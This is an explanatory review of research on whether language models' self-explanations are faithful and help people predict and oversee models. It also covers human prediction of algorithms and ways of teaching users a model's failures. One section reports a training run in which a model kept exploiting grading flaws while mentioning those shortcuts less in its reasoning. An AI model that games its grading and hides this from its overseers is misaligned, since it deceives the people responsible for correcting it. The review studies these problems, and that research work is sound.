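Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. Someone who reads this explanation would expect GPT-4 to also answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered no.

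GPT-4's explanation was *plausible*, meaning that it seems correct and logical to a reader. An overseer needs a *faithful* explanation, one that matches what determines the model's answers. An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. For example, if a model always prefers the longer of two essays and gives length as its reason, length is a poor reason, but a reader can use it to correctly predict which essay the model will choose next time.

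Researchers can't directly observe what drives a language model's answers, so they check whether the reasons it gives fit its other outputs. Chen and colleagues show how this check can mislead with an imagined model that explains an answer by stating that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader would expect it to say that pigs can use chopsticks, but if the model doesn't treat pigs as omnivores, it can say no without contradicting its explanation. A correct prediction doesn't prove that the stated reasons drove the answer either, because they may contain facts that would help someone predict any model.

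Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used consistency checks on the models of the time. They found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task, and concluded that people can't trust self-explanations in general. Self-explanations could still help on some tasks.

### The first measurements

Chen and colleagues tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Language models wrote variations of the original question to suit each explanation. Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each new question. The workers found an implied answer for 59% of the new questions. On those, their predictions matched GPT-3.5's answers 77% of the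 time and GPT-4's 81% to 84% of the time.

Guessing would score 50%, but nobody made predictions without the explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations added. In a separate check, the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen. People's predictions then matched the model 38% of the time, compared with 83% for normal explanations. People were clearly using what they had read, but they had also seen the wrong answer, which alone could have misled them.

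Other people rated how plausible each explanation was, and their ratings had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well the explanation predicted the model's other answers. Different people's ratings correlated at about 0.38, so the ratings weren't just noise. The prediction scores may have been just noise, since each came from a handful of questions, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Even so, the result gives developers little reason to hope that training a model to write explanations people like will also make the model easier to predict. The ratings from Hase and Bansal's participants also didn't track how much an explanation helped them.

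### What happened when people saw the reasons

Hong and Roth added the missing comparison. They also used StrategyQA, and collected answers and reasons from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. They changed each question in seven ways. Three sets of changed questions came from the three models, and the other four followed set rules: adding a condition meant to reverse the answer, swapping a key term for a related one, strengthening or weakening a word such as "all", or adding a relevant fact.

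The 28 human participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They predicted GPT-4's answers first without seeing its reasons, then again with the reasons shown. They had to answer yes or no every time, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

When participants saw the model's reasons, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, where 4 meant "confident". They still got more than a third of their predictions wrong. With 700 predictions in each round, chance alone could easily produce a two-point gain. Practice could also have contributed, because everyone saw the questions without reasons first. Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations improve people's predictions, but their data are also consistent with no improvement.

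The reasons were least useful when they didn't address what had changed. For example, one question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The model answered no, because Oscars and pins differ in purpose, size and weight, and the game would probably damage the statuettes. In the changed question, the Oscars had been modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. This removes the objections about size and weight but not those about purpose and damage, so the reader can't tell whether the model will still answer no. On questions with an added condition like this, people predicted the model's answer correctly 36% of the time without reasons and 40% with them, both worse than tossing a coin.

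People predicted the model's answers better when its reasons stated a rule they could apply to the new question. One participant read that some American schools offer free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict the model's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. But a persuasive detail could also mislead people. Another participant switched from a correct prediction about police officers to a wrong one after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

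### Language models as predictors

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions, and the models' scores improved far more than people's did. Reasons raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. However, these models could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as a wrong answer, so a model could raise its score just by guessing more often.

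The table separates the two effects for GPT-4.1 when it predicted GPT-4's answers from step-by-step reasons. The figures are averages over the seven kinds of question, calculated from Hong and Roth's results. The last row shows what the result would have been if GPT-4.1 had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess.

| GPT-4.1's predictions | Without reasons (%) | With reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|
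| Questions on which it made a guess | 64 | 81 |
| Guesses that were right | 84 | 86 |
| Right overall, with refusals counted as wrong | 54 | 70 |
| Right overall, with coin tosses instead of refusals | 72 | 79 |

Most of the 16-point gain came from extra guesses. Replacing refusals with coin tosses reduces the gain to about seven points, which is still larger than people's two-point gain. This comparison is fairer because people could not decline to answer.

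These language models were also poor substitutes for people. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same prediction as people on 60% of questions without reasons and 59% with them. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on an average of 57% in both cases. Two predictors guessing at random would agree on about half.

Chen and colleagues had found much closer agreement, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On StrategyQA, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.49, and people's agreement with each other was 0.50. Their task was narrower, because people judged what an explanation implied and could answer that it implied nothing. On a second task, choosing which of two replies to a post readers would prefer, people agreed with each other so little (0.27) that GPT-4 could easily match that level. Chen and colleagues used only GPT-4 to make predictions on that task, and it predicted 85% to 93% of answers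 correctly. Some of those answers were its own, which may have made them easier to predict.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 changed questions

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, made the predictions, and no people took part.

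The questions came from seven datasets. Six contained records of people, and the models had to predict, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The seventh contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. For the records, the changed question was another real record that differed in at most two details, which avoided impossible cases such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. For the dilemmas, the researchers changed how many of each kind of character were in danger.

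Reasons improved the predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Mayne and colleagues also express each gain as a share of the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a normalized gain of 0.0955 / 0.275 = 35%. This means the reasons removed about a third of the errors on net. Across the 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Some errors were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. But a predictor who knew the most likely answer to every question would have achieved a normalized gain of 78% for one model and 91% for another. The actual gains for those two models were about 35%, so randomness explains only part of the remaining errors.

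How much the reasons helped also depended on who was predicting.

| Predictor | Accuracy without reasons (%) | Accuracy with reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 |

GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash predicted better without reasons and gained only about five points from seeing them. Without reasons, all five predictors often expected the answer to change when it didn't, and they made this mistake less often with them. Just knowing how often the model changes its answers might also prevent some of these mistakes. It is hard to guess where people would fall in this table. Hong and Roth's participants gained less than any of these predictors, but they were predicting a much older model's answers to different questions.

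### How much the reasons reveal about the model itself

An explanation of why a patient probably has heart disease may help someone predict what any competent model will do. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each model's reasons with those of an unrelated model that had given the same answer. A model's own reasons helped more in all five families of models, but another model's reasons provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9% with a model's own reasons and 31.7% with another model's.

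Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. That is reasonable, but such knowledge would explain only a small part of the improvement. The rest could come from general knowledge of the subject, or from different models reaching the same answer for similar reasons. The explanations help an overseer predict a model either way, but they may be less useful for finding what is peculiar to that model, such as an unusual bias.

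The normalized gain also varied widely between tasks. It was 43% on diabetes records but only 6% on the car dilemmas, where reasons made some small models harder to predict. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, this principle still implied continuing straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Both choices would kill the men. A preference for saving women would explain this, but a single pair of answers can't establish that GPT-5.2 has that preference.

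Mayne and colleagues call reasons "highly misleading" when all five predictors get the changed question wrong after reading them. This happened for about 6% to 9% of questions with the leading models and up to 15% with the smallest. The label is somewhat harsh, because it includes questions the predictors would have got wrong anyway. A model can also explain itself candidly without helping a predictor. In another dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 said it had picked one option "arbitrarily".

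A model's explanation can also leave out something important. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained a prediction of someone's income without mentioning race or marital status, then changed its prediction when those details changed. However, Mayne and colleagues found no general sign that models' explanations hid the influence of race, sex or age in the income task. Misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, which suggests that the models were worse at describing how they combined ordinary evidence.

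Two further results could help an overseer decide when to rely on an explanation. In a test with Qwen3-32B, reasons became less useful as more details differed between the original case and the new one. For the commercial models, reasons were more useful when the model reported high confidence. For Claude Opus 4.5, they added 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium. Across all the models, however, reported confidence did not predict whether the answer itself was correct.

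### Reasons before or after the answer

A model can write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, or justify its answer afterwards. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in how well the two help people predict what the model will do, and neither did Hong and Roth in their experiment on StrategyQA. Chen and colleagues had expected step-by-step reasoning to help more, because the model produces it first and can draw on it for the answer.

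In a later experiment, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth had three small open models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted the models' exact answers to other questions about the same passages. Seeing the models' step-by-step reasons raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while seeing justifications they gave after answering raised it by only 3 to 4. No people made predictions in this experiment either.

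The choice of questions may explain much of this gain. One changed question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and the model's reasoning included this fact, which nearly gave away the correct prediction of "no answer". Much of the helpful information was about the passage rather than the model. Giving GPT-5 mini the reasons from Llama 3, an older Meta model, raised its accuracy by 24 points when predicting Llama 3 and by an average of 18 points when predicting the other two models. But in one case, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted a name, then changed its prediction to "no answer" after reading the reasoning.

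Mayne and colleagues found the opposite with the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations for users helped predictors more than their full reasoning did. The useful parts of the reasoning were probably harder to find, because it averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations. These results don't support a general rule that one kind of explanation is better.

### Why a follow-up question may not help

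Someone who doubts an explanation will naturally ask the model to clarify it. But each reply is another output of the same model, so it may be just as unreliable as the explanation it is supposed to clarify. It also depends on the conversation so far. If *g* is the model, *x′* a new question and *h* the earlier conversation, then the reply during the conversation is

*g*(*h*, *x′*)

and the answer in a new conversation is

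*g*(*x′*)

If the user in the Casablanca example had asked GPT-4 to confirm that all pork is hard to find there, the model, with its own explanation in *h*, could easily have agreed and then given the same answer about pork belly. Another user who asked only about pork belly could still have received the opposite answer, because the input would not have included the explanation. Consistent replies within one conversation are therefore weak evidence about what the model will do in others.

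The model may also adapt its reasons to what the person asking seems to want to hear. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists this tendency among the causes of coherent but misleading explanations. It also notes that both the answer and the explanation can change when someone asks the same question again. A single contradiction or a single consistent answer may therefore be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues suggest that follow-up questions could still help a person apply a model's stated reasons correctly, by revealing what information the model has, such as whether it treats pigs as omnivores. An overseer can also ask the model the changed question several times, in new conversations, to test its behaviour directly instead of asking it to describe that behaviour.

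In all four experiments in this section, each predictor saw one explanation and could not reply to it. Chen and colleagues left dialogue to future work, and Hong and Roth list its absence as a limitation. An experiment could let some people question the model about its reasons while others read only its first explanation, then have both groups predict its answers in new conversations.

### When training changes the written reasons

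Training can also make a model's stated reasons less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a good score without doing the task properly, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model didn't take fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

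Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run without the pressure on written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

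The 61% figure counts words related to shortcuts, so it doesn't mean that the model concealed 61% of its shortcuts. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and the total grew in line with the signs in the solutions, to 126, the number taken silently would rise from about 11 to 46. The number with some mention would fall only from 89 to 80. The model would still mention most of its shortcuts but write much less about them.

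Google measured what the model wrote and did, but didn't test whether anyone could predict its behaviour from the reasoning. In Google's run, the model mentioned shortcuts less often while the problem grew, so someone who judged progress by those mentions would have thought it was shrinking. This matters for prediction because the prediction experiments used questions on which models had no obvious incentive to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues say it is unknown whether reasons that help in such cases would still help if a model had an incentive to conceal them.

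## Cases where people predicted well

In many experiments so far, people did little better than chance at predicting a model. But Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found algorithms that people predicted correctly 85% of the time after looking at their output for only a few minutes. Some of these algorithms ran on large neural networks. They argue that accuracy depends on whether an algorithm follows a concept people already have, however complex its workings are.

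### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

The 1,250 participants each saw a feed of political Twitter posts, with each post's date, likes, retweets, replies and views. One of 25 algorithms had ranked the feed, and about 50 people saw each ranking. At first the feed showed six posts from the top eighth of the ranking and six from the bottom eighth, and people could load more.

After studying the feed for at least a minute, participants saw pairs of new posts and predicted which of the two the algorithm would rank higher. They got feedback on ten practice pairs but not on the 30 test pairs. This task is forward simulation, and guessing would score 50%. Participants had no query access, so they couldn't write their own posts to see how the algorithm would rank them.

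Popowski and colleagues propose that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Available*: the concept behind the ranking comes easily to mind in that setting.
- *Compact*: people can think of it as a single idea.
- *Aligned*: people and the algorithm agree on how the concept applies to a given post.

The table shows one algorithm that meets all three and one that fails each.

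| Algorithm | Posts it ranked highest | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | The most toxic, as rated by a neural network | None |
| Odd digits | Those with the largest share of odd digits in their likes, views and other counts | Available |
| Engagement ratio | Those with the highest value of likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Compact |
| Noisy likes | Those with the most likes, after some posts had swapped places at random | Aligned |

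Few people would think of the odd-digits rule, even though it is simple enough for a child to apply. Most people can recognize a vicious post, although nobody could follow the calculations the toxicity network uses to detect one.

On average, people were right 85% of the time with the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time with the other 20. The next table breaks this down by the conditions each algorithm met. Its percentages come from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model and describe a typical participant, so the first one is slightly higher than the plain average of 85%.

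| Conditions met | Number of algorithms | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5 | 89 |
| Available and compact | 4 | 58 |
| Compact and aligned | 4 | 58 |
| Available and aligned | 4 | 53 |
| Aligned only | 2 | 58 |
| Compact only | 2 | 53 |
| Available only | 2 | 49 |
| None | 2 | 48 |

Meeting two conditions was hardly better than meeting one. People averaged at least 79.6% with each of the five algorithms and at most 61.6% with each of the others. If the classification were unrelated to predictability, these five would have had a one in 53,130 chance of ranking highest.

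### What people thought the algorithm was doing

After the test, participants described how they thought the algorithm worked, and the researchers rated how closely each description matched the real rule. People with a full match predicted 97.5% of the test pairs correctly, those with a strong match 90%, and those whose description was completely wrong averaged 55%. The main difficulty was working out the rule, since people who did so could nearly always apply it.

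Only 133 people gave a strong or full match, and 125 of them had one of the five algorithms that met all three conditions. Popowski and colleagues report that 61% of the people with those algorithms gave such a match, compared with less than 1% of everyone else. But about 50 people had each algorithm, so 125 is only about half of the people with those five.

People who didn't find the rule usually guessed something they could see on the screen. When the algorithm ignored likes, views and other measures of engagement, 44% of participants still thought it used them. More than 50 people started with a simple idea, got a practice pair wrong, and added more features to explain the miss. They rarely said how the features combined, so vague theories like "views, retweets and date" were very hard to disprove.

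About 8% of participants scored 80% or more even though their description matched the algorithm's rule weakly or not at all. One person whose algorithm used the engagement ratio put the shorter post on top and was right 87% of the time. Two people whose algorithm counted words such as "I" and "we" ranked posts of a certain age lower and were almost always right. These participants' rules happened to agree with the algorithms on the posts in the experiment.

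People can predict an algorithm well while misunderstanding it, which is a problem for anyone who uses simulation accuracy to measure understanding. One algorithm ranked posts by writing quality, but someone who thought it ranked less toxic posts higher would have predicted the order of 85% of pairs correctly. They would have gone wrong on a friendly post full of mistakes. Query access would help, because a person could write such a post and see how the algorithm ranks it instead of waiting for one to appear.

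### Whether the conditions are necessary and sufficient

The claim that the conditions are sufficient is nearly true by definition. A person will predict an algorithm correctly if a concept comes to mind, they can grasp it as one idea, and they apply it just as the algorithm does. The interesting question is whether anyone can tell in advance which algorithms meet the conditions. Popowski and colleagues judged for themselves whether each algorithm met each condition, yes or no, and their labels did separate the predictable algorithms from the rest.

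The test pairs made this separation easier. One post in each pair came from the top eighth of the ranking and the other from the bottom eighth, so people never had to compare two similarly rude posts. Accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary pairs, because people and algorithms disagree most about close cases.

People scored lower on the noisy algorithms partly because the noise limits how well anyone can predict. If the swaps put 30% of pairs in a random order, even someone who knew the rule could expect to score only 85%. We can learn little about how people form mental models from this part of the difference.

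An earlier preregistered version of the experiment, with 12 algorithms, partly contradicted the claim that all three conditions are necessary. People predicted a ranking by likes divided by views significantly better than chance, although the researchers had classified it as not compact. Many of them were using other rules that happened to agree with the ranking. In a follow-up study, the researchers chose posts for which those rules failed, and accuracy fell.

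They then dropped this algorithm from the main experiment, partly because it was unclear whether a rule with two features counts as compact. The follow-up makes their explanation credible. But if the theory can't classify a rule with two features, it offers little guidance about real systems, which usually have many more.

A further result, for the engagement ratio algorithm, fits the theory poorly. Ranking posts by retweets alone would have given the same order as the algorithm for 82% of pairs, but people predicted the order correctly for no more than about 60% on average, even though retweets are a single, familiar idea and the count was shown on every post. Perhaps ten practice pairs were too few for people to find the shortcut.

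More time or a hint could also make an unavailable concept available. Someone who learns that a feed ranks posts by the number of commas can count them. The conditions therefore describe what people work out by themselves in a few minutes and may not limit what they can learn with help.

### From a single rule to a general-purpose assistant

Each of the 25 algorithms did one job, whereas a general-purpose assistant answers questions, writes code and gives advice. No single concept covers all of that, so the assistant as a whole does not meet the compactness condition.

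The conditions are more useful when applied to one behaviour at a time. "It refuses to help with weapons" is a single, familiar idea, so an overseer may predict clear cases well after seeing a few examples. Predicting borderline cases depends on whether the overseer and the assistant agree on what counts as helping with weapons, and the experiment left such cases out.

Even a familiar concept can mislead when a person's judgment of it differs from the measurement. In the chatbot experiments by Karny and colleagues, people's ratings of empathy were far from the model's internal scores, so in the theory's terms, empathy was available and compact but not aligned.

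No short description covers all the questions a model gets wrong, so people predict its mistakes by assuming it is like a person. But some of its failures may fall into groups that can each be described briefly, and people could learn those descriptions.

### Which failures are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two numbers to decide whether a group of questions is worth warning people about:

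coverage = errors in the group / all of the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a test, and 20 of them are in a group of 60 questions about fractions. The group's coverage is 20/100 = 20%. The model got the other 40 questions in the group right, so the error ratio is 20/40 = 0.5, meaning the model got one in three of the group's questions wrong.

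A warning is useful only if both numbers are fairly high. A warning about "difficult questions" might cover most of the errors, but it would also steer people away from many correct answers. A group of three questions that the model always gets wrong has a very high error ratio, but few people will ask one of them. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5 and suggest a lower one for fields such as medicine, where errors do more harm.

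They applied this to 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill each one requires. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, five skills passed the threshold, together covering 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, only one skill passed, covering 11.2%. They excluded one skill with zero accuracy as an outlier, although a skill the model always gets wrong would be the most useful one to teach people about. Still, the comparison suggests that a better model's remaining errors can be more scattered, so a short list of warnings covers a smaller share of them.

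### Twenty people learn the patterns

In the user study, 20 people read 20 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU collection. For each, they said whether they would use GPT-3.5 Turbo, would not, or were uncertain. They then learned short descriptions of what the model is good and bad at, practised with feedback, and answered the same 20 questions again.

Eighteen of the 20 people scored higher the second time (*p* = 0.0009). The gain averaged 20 percentage points among people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points among those with it. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. The researchers had first tried crowd workers, but trusted only two of the last six to have understood the task.

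The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could come from seeing the questions twice. The scoring is a bigger concern. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and the right answer to them was apparently "uncertain". To get these right, people had to remember what the descriptions covered rather than predict what the model would do. Scores on these five questions rose from 0% to 63%, which adds about 16 points to the overall average and could be most of the improvement.

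On the other questions, the effect depended on the subject.

| Subject | Correct before teaching (%) | Correct after teaching (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13 | 87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 60 | 92 |
| Sociology | 33 | 67 |
| High-school statistics | 50 | 31 |
| Machine learning | 50 | 8 |
| Moral scenarios | 64 | 12 |

People's predictions improved most on subjects that the descriptions named, and got worse on some of the others. Before they were taught, participants predicted that the model would fail on 16 of the moral-scenario questions they saw. Afterwards they predicted failure on only three, although the model was prone to fail on these questions. The descriptions didn't mention moral scenarios, but Stringham and colleagues suspect that people took a statement that the model does well on sociology to cover questions about right and wrong. Similarly, people seem to have applied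 a warning about calculations to statistics and machine learning, where the model did better than they expected.

This side effect could do damage, because the participants were more cautious before the teaching. A list of strengths can lead people to rely too much on the model in areas that nobody tested.

### Why an earlier attempt found no benefit

The questions and descriptions came from *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which had found no benefit from teaching people about GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers' software searched for groups of cases in which people relied on a model too much or too little, and a language model then described each group. Participants saw the model's answer and a one-sentence explanation when they answered each question. Those who had learned the descriptions were right 74.4% of the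 time, compared with 75.0% for those who hadn't.

The same method worked in a second task, in which people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with the help of an image model. Teaching raised accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6%. That task has only two options, so someone who realizes that the model is wrong also knows the right answer. With four options, they would still have to choose among the other three.

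Stringham and colleagues therefore argue that the earlier study measured the wrong thing, because a person may know that the model is likely to fail and still be unable to answer the question. Rough arithmetic supports this. The model was wrong on about 27 of every 100 questions. If teaching helped people notice five more of these errors, they would answer at most two or three of the five correctly, since people without help were right on 53% of all questions. The study couldn't have detected such a small gain, because the 95% interval for the effect of teaching runs from about −5 to +4 points.

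But the newer study didn't measure how often people answered the questions correctly. It also had different participants and added the five unmatched questions, so it doesn't show that the measure alone explains the different results.

Mozannar and colleagues give other reasons. GPT-3.5 Turbo was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so there was little to gain from overruling it. Its explanations also sometimes included a statement that it couldn't tell which answer was right, which was a warning to everyone, taught or not.

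Vague descriptions from the software, such as "Various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics", probably didn't help either. When Stringham and colleagues tested the software on groups of failures they already knew about, its descriptions scored at most 3.25 out of 5 for how well they matched those groups. When they just gave GPT-4o the list of errors and asked what the errors had in common, its descriptions often scored higher, sometimes above 4.

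### Learning patterns or finding them

A person who probes a model has to find its failure patterns without such a list. An earlier experiment, in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), shows that this can be hard even with help. People answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI that was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others.

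Participants worked through nine examples that the researchers had selected to show the AI's strengths and weaknesses, saw the right answers, and wrote down a lesson from each. Only 25 of 50 people wrote the correct lessons, and 14 of 50 did when LIME selected the examples and there was less supporting information. The others often wrote rules that were too broad. For example, some wrote that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good at questions about musicians. People with correct lessons did better on the later questions, though that may be because they were paying more attention. No real model fails in as simple a pattern as this AI did, and people who probe a model on their own must also come up with the examples.

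Experienced people can find individual failures quickly. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), practitioners who tested models with the help of another language model tried 1.67 inputs a minute, and about half of those inputs exposed a failure. They sorted the failures into topics with names such as "Model cannot do Math". Such names are easy to remember, like the word lists that helped people flip the labels of hotel reviews, but may be far too broad. For example, GPT-4o failed often enough to pass the threshold on only one of the school mathematics skills.

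Patterns that people find by hand can also be due to luck. For example, a model might get 20% of questions wrong in every subject. Someone who asks it ten questions in each of 50 subjects can expect to find about six subjects with at least four errors (a ratio of errors to correct answers of 0.67 or more), even though the model is no worse at those subjects than at the others.

Automated searches have the same problem on a larger scale. Repantis (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, compared proposed error patterns with decoys and reported a pattern only if its difference in error rates passed a threshold set by the decoys. On samples from two public benchmarks, a standard search tool found groups with high error rates, but none of the patterns Repantis tested passed the threshold. Anyone who writes warnings for others should first check each pattern on new questions.

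People who probe a chatbot also need to know the right answers. In Popowski and colleagues' experiment, people could see from the feed what the algorithm had done, but a wrong answer from a chatbot can look just like a right one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss hard science and logic questions with an assistant that either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the accurate assistant 67% of the time and on the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, so people showed no sign of being able to tell the two apart.

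People who are given a list of a model's known failures don't have to check its answers themselves, because whoever wrote the list had the correct answers. Probing could correct the mistakes people make when they use such a list. Stringham and colleagues' participants couldn't try the model on the questions they were judging. If they had been able to, someone who assumed that a strength in sociology extends to moral scenarios could have checked by asking the model a dozen questions about moral scenarios, provided they had the correct answers for comparison.

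## Overseeing capable models

An overseer who understands a model still has to notice when it goes wrong. Among the people who priced apartments with a model's help, those who could see its coefficients were less able to correct its worst mistake. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who know more about a language model catch more of its errors.

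### Knowing how a writing assistant works

The experiment compared *functional* mental models, which cover how to use a system, with *structural* ones, which also cover how the system works. Rismani and colleagues randomly assigned 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to watch one of two videos. The four-minute functional video explained how to request suggestions and steer them with written instructions. The nine-minute structural video included the same material and also explained that a language model generates candidate suggestions and that software filters them. It then described how the user's text and instructions change the suggestions.

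Participants then took a seven-question quiz. Three of the questions covered material explained only in the longer video. People who had watched that video got 2.4 of the three right on average, compared with 1.2 for the others, so they knew more about the mechanism. But participants didn't have to predict any suggestions, so the study doesn't show whether people who watched the longer video also had better simulation accuracy.

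Next, participants had 15 minutes, or 20 if they asked, to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever they pressed the Tab key, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, released in 2023, offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had planted one spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. They expected the structural group to accept fewer of the flawed suggestions and to write letters with fewer mistakes.

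The results went the other way. The *p*-values in the table are two-sided, which meant doubling the last two from the paper.

| Measure | Functional video | Structural video | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted suggestions with a planted mistake (%) | 14.6 | 22.6 | 0.084 |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.015 |
| Agreement that the assistant was easy to use (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.044 |
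| Agreement that suggestions were free of errors (1 to 5) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.14 |

The structural group's finished letters also had more language errors, by about two thirds of a standard deviation according to the grammar checker Grammarly (*p* ≈ 0.025). Ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone did not differ significantly.

Both groups exercised some oversight. Everyone noticed mistakes in the suggestions, and someone accepting suggestions at random would have picked a faulty one 40% of the time. Some participants also accepted a faulty suggestion and then fixed it.

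It is doubtful that the extra knowledge did harm. The functional group had more native English speakers (16 of 24) than the structural group (10 of 24). When Rismani and colleagues adjusted for native language, the difference in faulty suggestions per word was no longer significant (*p* = 0.073). They report no such adjustment for errors in the finished letters, although participants wrote about 60% of that text themselves. In a pilot with eight people, the structural group accepted fewer faulty suggestions. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that knowing the mechanism helped people catch errors, and only weak evidence that it made them worse at it.

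Rismani and colleagues suggest that the longer video may have led people to trust the assistant too much, but their survey had no question about trust. Or the video may have explained the wrong part of the system. The mistakes came from a separate step that rewrote some of the suggestions, and the published outline of the videos doesn't mention that step. The most useful thing to know was that two in five suggestions contained a mistake. Lessons of that kind helped people predict GPT-3.5 Turbo's failures, at least on the subjects the lessons covered.

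### When the model acts for the user

A writing assistant waits for the user to accept each suggestion. An AI agent carries out a task itself, for example by operating a web browser, so its user has to anticipate a series of actions. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) reports on 31 people who tried two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Each person attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

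Most participants were generally impressed and completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple. But the agents' abilities often didn't match what participants expected. The agents also acted as if participants already trusted them, before giving them reason to, and produced more messages than participants could comfortably follow. Most participants were new to agents, and their frequent use of chatbots evidently hadn't prepared them.

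The moderator regularly asked participants what they expected to happen next. Researchers could measure simulation accuracy by scoring such answers against what the agent then did, but this study was qualitative and had no comparison group. It shows that the agent did not always do what participants expected, but not how often this happened.

Even a good mental model of an agent may not be enough for a long task. If a person predicts each of the agent's steps correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, they will predict all 20 steps of a task correctly only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An overseer may not need to predict every step, but does need to anticipate the ones that are hard to undo, such as a payment.

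### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. They must also be able to watch for unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop the system. The law requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

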